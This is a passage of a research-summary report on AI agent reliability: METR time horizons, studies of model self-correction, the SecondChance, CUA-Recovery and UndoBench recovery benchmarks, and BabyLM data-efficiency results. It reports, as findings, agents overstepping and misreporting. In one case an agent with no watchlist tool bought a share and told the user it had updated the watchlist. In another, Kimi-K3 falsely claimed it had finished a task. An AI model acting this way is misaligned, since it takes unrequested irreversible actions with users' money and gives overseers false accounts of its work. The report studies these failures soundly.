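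If tasks of equal length vary this much, an average over them is a poor guide to any particular one. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, reanalysed the data with a model that gives each task its own difficulty. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but at less than a minute for a task chosen at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

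METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects some of this variation, since they fit it to all the tasks at once. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and found 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's estimates. He suspected that the post had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, so the data are weakest on the long tasks, where people's advantage is supposed to appear.

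### Comparing agents with METR's testers

Another way to compare agents with people is to find the tasks on which an agent succeeds more often. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a human-relative horizon as the task length at which the agent's logistic curve of success rate against task length crosses the human one. The agent is more reliable on tasks shorter than this horizon, and people are more reliable on longer ones.

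OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for METR's testers. But its success rate fell more steeply as tasks got longer, and the two curves crossed at about 4.5 hours, beyond which the testers did better. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the curves crossed at about 7.3 hours.

The curves for people and Claude Opus 4.5 crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to the post, this figure should not be taken literally. The slopes were 0.38 for people and 0.40 for Claude, so the curves were almost parallel, and a small change in either slope would move the crossing point a long way. Still, by METR's fitted curves, Claude did at least as well as the testers on tasks of any practical length.

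Whether people are more reliable than this Claude model on a day's work depends on how often they would succeed if they had a good reason to persist. METR's curve puts their chance of success on 16-hour tasks at 22%, which METR thinks is too low. If the true figure were 50%, Claude's human-relative horizon would be only 36 minutes.

The two kinds of curve also give different results for Claude Opus 4.5. On the logistic curve, its success falls with task length almost as slowly as people's. Ord had expected the Weibull curve to show the same, since the model had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% one. But Hamilton's estimate of its *k* was similar to those for other AI models, and Ord's only explanation was that there is little data on any one model.

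An agent can have a slope close to people's without recovering from mistakes as they do, because unexpected failures on easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve. METR demonstrated this in March 2026 by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, so the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the hypothetical agent was better than the real one, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

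METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on groups of similar tasks that it had left out of the fit. Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. The differences in slope between models, including the one that made Claude Opus 4.5 look similar to people, may therefore be mostly noise.

### How firm are the latest figures?

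METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR cannot reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which it has examined in more detail, at 11 hours 59 minutes after correcting a calculation error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The table shows how much this estimate depends on other choices.

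| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has made public | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusting for errors in the measured length of tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks. The drop came mainly from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, so a small number of tasks can shift the result by hours.

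The adjustment for length is very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts took between a third and three times the task's true length. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are especially likely to be overestimated, which inflates the measured horizons of the best models.

METR considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than any of these. The collection has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the margin of error is often a factor of two in each direction. METR changed the collection in January 2026 and thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

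Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, reported that a similar calculation based on chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s.

### The missing evidence at 99%

Most jobs need far more than 50% reliability, and the curves' estimates differ widely at those higher levels. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 implies 37 seconds. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon was one-twentieth of the logistic estimate. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible in advance, but considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

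The curves can agree at 50% and differ so much at 99% because METR has too few tasks to measure the difference. Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 attempts without a failure. Measuring a 99% horizon would therefore take about 300 different tasks of similar length, and METR has fewer than 300 tasks in total.

The tasks and their scoring would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of the tasks had faulty instructions or scoring that rejected correct answers, even a flawless agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

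People might not reach 99% on such a test either. In one of its alternative curves, METR assumed that AI models fail 0.5% of even the easiest tasks. It took the idea from research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. A person who failed 1% would barely reach 99% on tasks that take a few seconds, before length had any effect.

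## Can AI systems notice and repair their own mistakes?

Researchers can start an agent from a known mistake and record what it does next. This tests more directly whether the agent notices the mistake and does anything about it, which success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show.

Suppose a customer asks a phone company's AI agent to turn on roaming, and the agent turns it on for the wrong line. The company's system reports success because the command was valid. To recover, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out which action caused it, undo that action, and finish what the customer asked for. If it had an 80% chance of completing each of these four steps, it would recover only 41% of the time. Improving one step helps little if another nearly always fails.

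### Asking a model to check its answer

In 2023, many researchers hoped that language models could improve their answers just by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review included in the prompt. The model had up to two rounds of reviewing and answering again.

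| Model | Test | First answer | After reviewing every answer | After reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

The last column shows why earlier studies had reported large gains. Those studies used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model was right, so accuracy could not fall. Even guessing would have raised it. The common-sense questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the options not yet rejected, two rounds would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

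Without the answer key, the models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a maths problem, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than corrected a mistake. GPT-4 gave about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so even if it had corrected half of its mistakes, changing more than one in 42 of its right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its accuracy.

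Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the request that the model review its answer, but accuracy still fell. They also found that one reported success came from poor initial instructions. In a writing task with many requirements, a review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But when they stated the requirements clearly at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8 and a review lowered it to 75.1.

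### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and repairing mistakes separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of cases. The models reported more mistakes in error-free solutions when asked about each step in turn.

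The researchers then told PaLM 2 where each mistake was. Their software deleted the wrong step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 wrote a different step and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. In most puzzles, restarting from a random step corrected about half as many.

Some of the solutions had reached the right answer despite a wrong step, and rewriting them sometimes made the answer wrong. On a puzzle about objects that change places, rewriting spoiled three of 45 right answers. Tyen and colleagues calculated that at this rate, a model's accuracy would fall from 99% to 92.8%. The sample is tiny, but the calculation shows that a repair method that helps a weak model can make a strong one less accurate.

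Newer models still had difficulty finding mistakes two years later. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models good at solving maths problems had trouble finding the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when given the correct solution.

A model's internal activity can contain evidence of a mistake that its answer does not reveal. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial maths problems with only correct solutions. The most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the numbers it depended on. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state detected about 60% of these mistakes after the model had named the quantity but before it did the calculation. An earlier paper in the same series (2024) found that a classifier could detect some mistakes before the model had written its first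 step. The human brain also produces an error signal when a person makes a mistake without noticing it.

### Training models to correct themselves

Ye and colleagues first used the classifier to prompt repairs. Whenever it detected a mistake, their software deleted the sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. The model solved more problems this way, but whether it wrote a better sentence still depended on chance.

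Ye and colleagues then tried to teach correction directly. Writers usually delete their mistakes before they publish, so published text contains few examples of someone making a mistake and immediately correcting it. (The Dutch speakers in Levelt's experiment, by contrast, left hundreds of repairs in the recordings.) Ye and colleagues added such examples to the model's training text, where some solutions included a wrong step, then a remark that it was a mistake, then the right step.

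Even when about half of the steps in the training text had a mistake inserted, the model usually wrote correct steps and corrected its rare mistakes. It solved more problems than a model trained on the same amount of error-free text. Up to a point, more mistakes in the training text led to better results.

Once a model had learned from error-free text, light fine-tuning on corrections barely improved its accuracy. This kind of further training adjusts only a small share of a model's parameters. Adjusting all the parameters worked if there were enough examples. Light fine-tuning did teach models to detect mistakes, so detection seems much easier to add than correction. The problems required no difficult arithmetic or common sense, so the gains may be smaller in realistic work.

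Reinforcement learning can teach a model to correct its mistakes without written examples. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. An attempt that starts badly, backtracks and reaches the right answer earns the same reward as one that is right throughout, so the model also learns to backtrack.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a Gemini model with an extra reward for correcting a wrong first answer on its second attempt. Before this training, the model's second attempts at competition maths problems were 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first attempts. After training, they were 4.4 points more accurate than its first attempts.

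*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding little besides correct final answers. During training, the model began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches, and its accuracy on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also learned to reason at much greater length, so self-correction does not account for the whole gain.

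Leading models now routinely write out their reasoning before they answer, check parts of it, and abandon approaches that fail. The finding that models make their answers worse by reviewing them therefore describes the models of 2023 better than today's. A reasoning model can catch a mistake before it acts, much as people in the button experiments stopped a wrong thumb movement before the button went down. But once an agent has sent a mistaken payment, it can't undo the mistake by revising its reasoning.

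### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An uncorrected mistake can also make later ones more likely. If a model's context, the text it can currently read, is full of errors, the model may continue the pattern by making another.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers. They gave models a simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and edited the record of each model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The larger that share, the more mistakes the model made on later steps. Making models larger did not solve the problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

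By itself, this effect would make an agent's hazard rate rise during a task, but METR's data suggest that the rate falls. The two findings are compatible if something else lowers the rate by more than this effect raises it, or if the apparent fall comes from combining tasks of unequal difficulty.

### SecondChance

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how agents recover from mistakes that other agents made while working. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made 4,568 attempts at 487 tasks. Some were customer service tasks for a phone company or a bank, from a successor to τ-bench. In others, agents followed a series of instructions that changed files or accounts, or used personal apps to do things such as make payments.

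A program compared every change the agents made with a reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible mistakes. The researchers selected 129 of these, balanced across different kinds of mistakes. They restored the records and the conversation to the moment just after each mistake and let other models continue. In the customer service tasks, a simulated customer replied to whatever the agent did.

The ten open-weight models attempted all 129 mistakes, while two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted the 75 outside the personal apps. Each model attempted each of its mistakes once at each of four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 runs. A run counted as a full recovery only if the agent corrected the mistake, finished the task and left other protected data intact. In customer service, the agent also had to follow company policy, tell the customer about the mistake and make no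 false claims.

| What the agent learned about the mistake | GPT-6.1 Sol corrected it | GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered | All 12 models corrected it | All 12 models fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| That an earlier action was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Which action was the mistake | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| What the action had changed and how to repair it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

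In SecondChance, telling most models that they had inherited a mistake, or even which action it was, made almost no difference. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is finding the mistake, but the models in their experiment had less to do once it was found. Software deleted the wrong step and made the model write another, whereas an agent in SecondChance had to decide for itself to interrupt the task and then find a new action that would reverse the damage. GPT-6.1 Sol was better at this. In customer service, it corrected 24% of mistakes without help, 29% when told there was a mistake, 37% when told which action it was, and 42% when given a repair plan.

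Models failed to recover in different ways. On the customer service mistakes with a known repair, GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer about the mistake in 74% of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the mistake in 61% of its runs but never corrected it. In about a quarter of its customer service runs, it left the mistake in place and made another change to the same record, for example by buying data for the wrong phone line.

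Ordinary success scores missed many uncorrected mistakes. Of the 84 runs that completed a task in the personal apps, 40 left the original mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In the tasks made up of a series of instructions, 84 runs with a plan corrected the mistake, but 13 of them later undid the correction. In a separate experiment, the researchers' software made the correction itself, and 20 of 180 runs still undid it at least once.

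### Mistakes that nobody could repair

In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user it had updated the watchlist. The trading system could cancel an order but not delete it, so no later action could restore the original records.

The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 mistakes were impossible to correct in this sense. They found a working correction for 57 and could not determine whether the other 57 could be corrected. The overall results therefore understate how well the models could correct the mistakes that were correctable.

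Counting only the mistakes with a known repair gives a fairer measure of ability. The two OpenAI models attempted 37 of these. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 81% of them and fully recovered from 54%, the best result of any model. Without a plan, it corrected 43% and fully recovered from 32%, including runs where it was told that a mistake existed or where the mistake was. Six of the 12 models fully recovered from fewer than 10% even with a plan.

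How long an agent has to correct a mistake also varies. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 of the original attempts step by step. In nine of them, the mistake became impossible to correct as soon as the agent made it, so only prevention would have helped. In 14, the agent could still have corrected the mistake at the end.

### Limits of SecondChance

These recovery rates are not estimates of the repair share (*r*) in ordinary work. The researchers chose the mistakes to cover different kinds, not to match how often each kind occurs. They also started from mistakes that had already changed something, which makes agents look worse at self-correction than they are because it leaves out any mistakes a model catches in its reasoning before it acts.

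Most runs also began with another model's mistake. An agent may find it harder to question a conversation it did not conduct, or it may find it easier because it has not already reasoned its way to the wrong action. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, and several of those were small. GPT-6.1 Sol ran at low reasoning effort, and the researchers turned reasoning off in some other models. In the main study, each model had only one run for each combination of mistake and level of help.

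The standard for full recovery is demanding, because an agent fails if it corrects a mistake without telling the customer. Most importantly, nobody tested whether people recover from the same mistakes. An employee who takes over a colleague's half-finished case, with no warning that anything is wrong, may well carry on from where the colleague stopped.

### Agents that resume their own failed attempts

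In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, resume their own failed attempts at desktop computer tasks that often involved several applications. For each of 619 failed attempts, the researchers identified the action that caused the failure and restored the computer to various points up to 25 steps after it, producing 2,250 starting points. The agents continued from the recorded history without being told that a mistake had been made.

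They did not do much better than the agents in SecondChance. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of noticing mistakes, 44%, when it resumed five steps after them. GPT-5.5 had the best completion rate, finishing 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when it resumed 20 steps after a mistake. Inheriting another model's work therefore cannot be the only reason agents recover so rarely.

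Noticing a mistake helped agents only slightly. On average, they finished the task in 15.6% of the runs in which they noticed the mistake and 12.2% of those in which they didn't. They often identified a problem but left the affected files unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

Many of the mistakes were hard to notice because their effects appeared late. In one case, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open his order history at step 3, continued anyway, and at step 43 wrongly reported that it had finished. Across all the failures, the median delay before a mistake became evident was 17 steps. Of the mistakes that became evident, 60% did so only at the final step.

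The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so they eventually lost sight of the one showing the mistake. Between 20 and 25 steps after a mistake, GPT-5.5's chance of noticing it rose from 16% to 21%, but its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a mistake's consequences become more obvious as they spread, while its cause becomes harder to trace.

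General ability did not reliably predict how often agents noticed their own mistakes. Kimi-K3 solved 67% of ordinary tasks in at least one of three attempts but noticed at most 18.5% of its own mistakes. OpenCUA-72B solved only 5% and noticed between 14% and 26%. All the mistakes came from failed attempts, so the test leaves out any that an agent repaired the first time. An agent that repairs most of its mistakes could still do badly on this test, which covers only the few that remain.

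Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on 8,577 recordings in which an agent made a mistake and then recovered. This raised the average share of its own mistakes that the model noticed from 20% to 35%, while an equal amount of training on successful attempts at the same tasks raised it to only 24%. After training on recoveries, the model also solved 24.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 9.2%. But it completed only 4.7% of tasks when it resumed immediately after a mistake, up from 1.2%, and none when it resumed 20 steps later.

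Agents can repair mistakes more easily if they can restart the task. In *CUADebug* (2026), a separate AI system diagnosed where an attempt had gone wrong, and agents did better when they ran the task again with its advice. With repeated diagnoses, they did almost as well as with human diagnoses. Most of the evidence comes from failures of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Also, a business cannot restart a task in this way after an agent has emailed a customer or paid a bill.

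### When the fault lies outside the agent

An agent may also have to recover from a fault it didn't cause. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it charges the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) deliberately caused faults like this in 12 business tasks. It ran each task with and without the fault to separate an agent's ability to do the task from its ability to recover. Two small Llama models completed 84% of runs without the fault and 47% of the matching runs with it. When the software repeated any action that seemed to have failed, 53% of runs produced a duplicate, such as a second payment.

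More capable models did no better by simply repeating the action. Without the fault, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of runs, but they recovered from it in only 21% of the runs where they had shown they could do the task. Repetition worked 78% of the time when the fault occurred before the action took effect, so there was nothing to duplicate.

These results depend more on the surrounding software than on the models, because the software determined how an agent retried an action. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise and ignore repeated requests, the recovery rate rose to 97%. Online shops use the same method to protect customers who press "pay" twice. UndoBench shows how much changing the agents' working environment can help, but provides little evidence about whether agents notice their own mistakes, which often produce no error message.

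### Are newer models closing the gap?

The most direct evidence comes from a smaller experiment by Dokme and colleagues, who tested three OpenAI models on the same 37 mistakes with known repairs, running each mistake three times. The table combines the results for customer service and series of instructions, giving 111 runs for each model at each level of help.

| Model | Corrected without help | Fully recovered without help | Corrected with a plan | Fully recovered with a plan |
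|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5% | 2% | 61% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 26% | 82% | 59% |

GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller model, so the comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol is more informative. The version of GPT-5.5 in the test dates from April 2026, so the improvement took only months. Both models ran with low reasoning effort, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the improvement.

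In customer service, GPT-5.5 finished the task without help in 36 of 54 runs but never corrected the mistake. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol finished it in 50 and corrected the mistake in 27, so it improved more at this than at finishing the task. Corrections rose less in tasks made up of a series of instructions, from 6 to 14 of 57 runs.

The experiment covers only one company's models and 37 mistakes, and all the customer service mistakes come from 14 phone company tasks. Its results fit other signs of progress. Earlier mistakes in the context are less likely to lead reasoning models to make more, and in METR's small sample of failures, o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4 had. But in the experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol without help left nearly two-thirds of the mistakes uncorrected, even though a known repair was available.

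People also missed around half of their errors when flying, describing patterns and solving statistical problems, so repairing the rest added only about 0.3 of a nine to their reliability. If GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 37% of its mistakes in ordinary work, it would gain 0.2 of a nine. The difference of about 0.1 would be far too small to explain a gap of several nines.

That comparison is rough, because the people were dealing with their own errors as they worked, while GPT-6.1 Sol was given selected mistakes that other models had made, all with known repairs. The restored tasks in SecondChance would allow a fairer test, because people could take over the same conversations and records, with the same tools and no warning.

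## Do people need less data than language models?

The measured difference between people and AI systems in repairing mistakes looks too small to explain a reliability gap of several nines. The remaining explanation is that people make fewer mistakes to begin with because they need less data or practice to reach a given level of performance (better sample efficiency). The usual example is that a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a large language model.

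### Counting the words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. That makes 24 to 84 million words in twelve years, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank reaches a similar figure from recordings in which adults spoke about 1,537 words an hour. At that rate, a child awake twelve hours a day would hear 561,000 words a month, or about 88 million by age 13.

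Other estimates go as high as a billion words. To reach that by age 20, a person would have to take in about 137,000 words a day, or 15 hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute. A billion is more plausible as a total for a long life with a lot of reading.

Large language models train on trillions of words. The size of the gap depends on which model and which age we choose.

| Words a person has heard or read | Words in a model's training data | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
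|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (a generous lifetime) | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 3 |
| 100 million (by about age 13) | 1 trillion | 10,000 | 4 |
| 100 million (by about age 13) | 10 trillion | 100,000 | 5 |
| 10 million (by age two to five) | 10 trillion | 1,000,000 | 6 |

This is why published estimates of the gap differ so much. Warstadt and colleagues put it at three or four orders of magnitude. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives ranges of 10 to 100 million words for young children and 1 to 10 trillion for models, which imply a gap of four to six orders of magnitude. Using the lower count for children makes sense when asking how people learn to speak in sentences, which most five-year-olds can do, but less sense when the learner is expected to read a contract.

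Developers usually count tokens, which are words and pieces of words, instead of whole words. In Frank's experiments, 24 million words of family conversation came to 47 million tokens. This factor of two matters little because the smallest ratio in the table is a thousand.

### Training a model on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn language from roughly as many words as a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The organisers supply a mixture of conversations, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may choose their own text.

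The tests include BLiMP, which tests grammar, and GLUE, which tests understanding. Each BLiMP item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, and the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. GLUE includes tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants give their models some extra training on the GLUE tasks before testing.

In the BabyLM competition's first year, the winning models outscored Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, on the competition's tests. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a grammar test, but all of them fell short of people on GLUE, a test of language understanding. A study presented at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children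 at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as being relevant. Models therefore seem able to learn grammar from far less text than large models get, but the best BabyLM methods can't match people's understanding using only as many words as a child gets.

Changes to the model's internal design and to what it has to predict helped most. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the text on either side. The organisers entered it as a baseline in 2025, and no new entry in the 100-million-word competition beat its best score.

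| Model (2025 competition) | Words of training text | Average score on language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, best version | 100 million | 63.0 |
| Best new entry, a diffusion model | 100 million | 58.4 |
| GPT-2, an ordinary design | 100 million | 55.4 |
| Best new entry, with adaptive masking | 10 million | 58.3 |
| GPT-2, an ordinary design | 10 million | 49.1 |

A diffusion model learns to restore text in which varying numbers of words are missing. Adaptive masking hides the words that the model currently predicts worst, so less of the training goes to words it already predicts well. With a tenth of the data, the model that used this method outscored an ordinary GPT-2. Better methods therefore seem to reduce the data needed for these tests about tenfold. However, the organisers intended GPT-2 as a naive baseline, and a more careful version would have narrowed the difference.

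*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) also lists adaptive masking, combined prediction tasks and diffusion among the features of strong entries. Training models to fill in blanks may help in other languages too. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which drew 18 teams, the two best systems were encoder-only models. These models read the text on both sides of each word.

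Curriculum learning, which orders the training text from simple to difficult, was popular but mostly failed to help. In 2025, when the rules limited models to about ten passes through their text, more computation did not reliably help either. Even with that limit, a model trained on 100 million words can read about a billion in total, while a child hears most sentences once.

Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first competition that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles how people learn. The results show that a neural network can learn grammar without trillions of words, but not how to get the rest of a large model's abilities from 100 million words.

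### Children speed up

Children learn to say their first words slowly, and then their vocabulary grows very fast. One explanation is that children start to say a word once they have heard it enough times. They could reach that point for many words at around the same age, even if they always learned the same amount from each hearing. Fast growth therefore does not by itself show that a child has become a better learner.

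Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, tested whether the drops get bigger. He used repeated checklists on which the parents of 1,841 American, Norwegian and Japanese children, aged between 8 and 36 months, had marked the words their child said. His model can be written as

odds that a child says a word = *c* × *t*^*κ*

Here *t* is the child's age, which stands in for the amount of speech heard, and *c* depends on the child and the word. If *κ* (kappa) is 1, each bit of experience adds the same amount to the odds, so twice as much experience doubles them. If *κ* is larger, later experience adds more than earlier experience.

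Frank's estimates of *κ* were between 10.6 and 13.3. Suppose an 18-month-old has a 25% chance of saying a certain word. At 20 months, the chance would be about 53% with a *κ* of 11.5, but 27% with a *κ* of 1. When Frank fixed *κ* at 1, the model predicted that children wouldn't learn some of the words on the checklist until they were about 21 years old.

He then trained GPT-2 models from scratch on between half a million and 24 million words of conversation with children. The largest amount is roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For each word, he measured how quickly the model got better at predicting it as the data grew, in the same units as *κ*. The models' values clustered around 1. When he applied this method to the children's data, their values were still far higher.

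The models' returns on new data followed a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to the amount of training data:

error = *E* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*D* is the number of words and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. *B* and *β* are constants fitted to the results. Frank found a *β* of about 0.32, so each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the error above *E*, whether the model had seen a million words or ten million. He calls this a constant proportional return. Children's proportional returns rose as they got older.

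With constant proportional returns, each further improvement takes much more data. At a *β* of 0.32, halving the avoidable error takes nearly nine times as much data. Halving it three times takes about 660 times as much, so a model that started with 24 million words would need 16 billion. If the law holds that far, a learner of this kind will need an enormous amount of text to become good, even if it does reasonably well at first.

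The study does not establish why the children's learning accelerated. Memory and the speed of recognising words both improve in the first three years, so some of the acceleration may come from the brain maturing. Children may also learn how to learn. For example, a child who knows the words for every animal in a picture except one can guess which animal "ibex" refers to. Parents' reports may also miss words that a child has known for months but cannot yet pronounce. Frank also used the children's ages to estimate how much speech they had heard, although recordings from four other studies showed no clear change in how much speech children heard per hour as they grew.

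### Is it the learner or the data?

Children might need fewer words than language models because adults speak to them in short sentences about things in front of them, which could be better training data.

Language models don't seem to benefit from child-directed speech. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Feng, Goodman and Frank in which models learned less from child-directed speech alone than from BabyLM's mixture of speech and writing. Frank adds that parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, so children probably don't get an ordered curriculum. If a child learns faster than a model from the same data, the difference probably comes from the learner.

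*Baby Scale* tested this with transcripts from cameras that young children wore at home. The researchers trained two kinds of small model on each of 20 English-speaking families' speech separately and on all of it together. They used only test questions whose words all appeared somewhere in the transcripts, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a low score.

A GPT-2 model trained on one family's speech got about 55% on a grammar test where guessing would get 50%. One trained on all 20 families' speech, or 2.8 million tokens, got 67%. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, the models stayed at 50% however much of the speech they were trained on. Models trained on conversations written by GPT-4 improved steadily on both tests as the data increased from 10 to 200 million tokens. Part of that difference is due to the larger amount of text, but in most comparisons performance also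 rose at a different rate with each doubling of the data.

Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed by several percentage points on the grammar test. The families whose speech taught models best tended to use more varied sentence structures and talk about a wider range of topics. The data therefore matter, which weakens the conclusion that everything depends on the learner. But this doesn't support the idea that children have an advantage because adults talk to them in a special way. Conversations written by GPT-4 seem to have taught a model better than real families' conversations did, yet children learned to talk from the real ones.

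### What a word count leaves out

A transcript contains only part of what a child learns from. When an adult says "ball", the child may be looking at one and can push it to see what happens. *Baby Scale* suggests that transcripts from home may contain too little about the wider world for a model to learn from, but a child can also learn that a dropped cup falls by watching it happen.

Giving small models pictures or a teacher has not helped much so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and none that learned by interacting with a larger model beat the best text-only entries. In one interactive system, a Llama model marked the small model's stories for coherence and creativity, and the small model learned from the marks. These are weak tests of whether pictures or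 teaching can help. The image competition drew only one entry in 2025, and a captioned photograph of a ball is a poor substitute for handling one. But children born blind also learn to talk, so sight cannot be essential for learning language.

Evolution is another reason to distrust the word count. A language model starts with random parameters, whereas natural selection has shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. If we treat that as earlier training, the child's hundred million words are only the last stage of the child's training.

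A child could inherit only a limited amount this way. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the parameters of a large model can take up hundreds. Babies can also learn whatever language they grow up with, so the genome cannot supply the words. It could supply an efficient way of learning and a few starting assumptions, for example that objects continue to exist when out of sight and that some things move because they have goals. We have no obvious way to convert these into an equivalent amount of training text.

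Evolution may explain why people learn efficiently, but they still do. An employer who trains a new assistant benefits from the assistant's inherited abilities without paying to develop them. Similarly, by the time a customer uses a model, the developer has already paid for its pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns from trillions of words.

Comparing word counts also leaves out how much each learner ends up knowing. A large model can answer questions about medicine, tax law and Roman history in dozens of languages and write programs in most programming languages. No person can do all that. If, purely for illustration, a model trained on 100,000 times as many words as a child and learned 1,000 times as much, it would need only 100 times as many words for each thing it learned. The BabyLM results partly fit this view. Models learned good grammar from 100 million words, but they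 had trouble with understanding that most people manage.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

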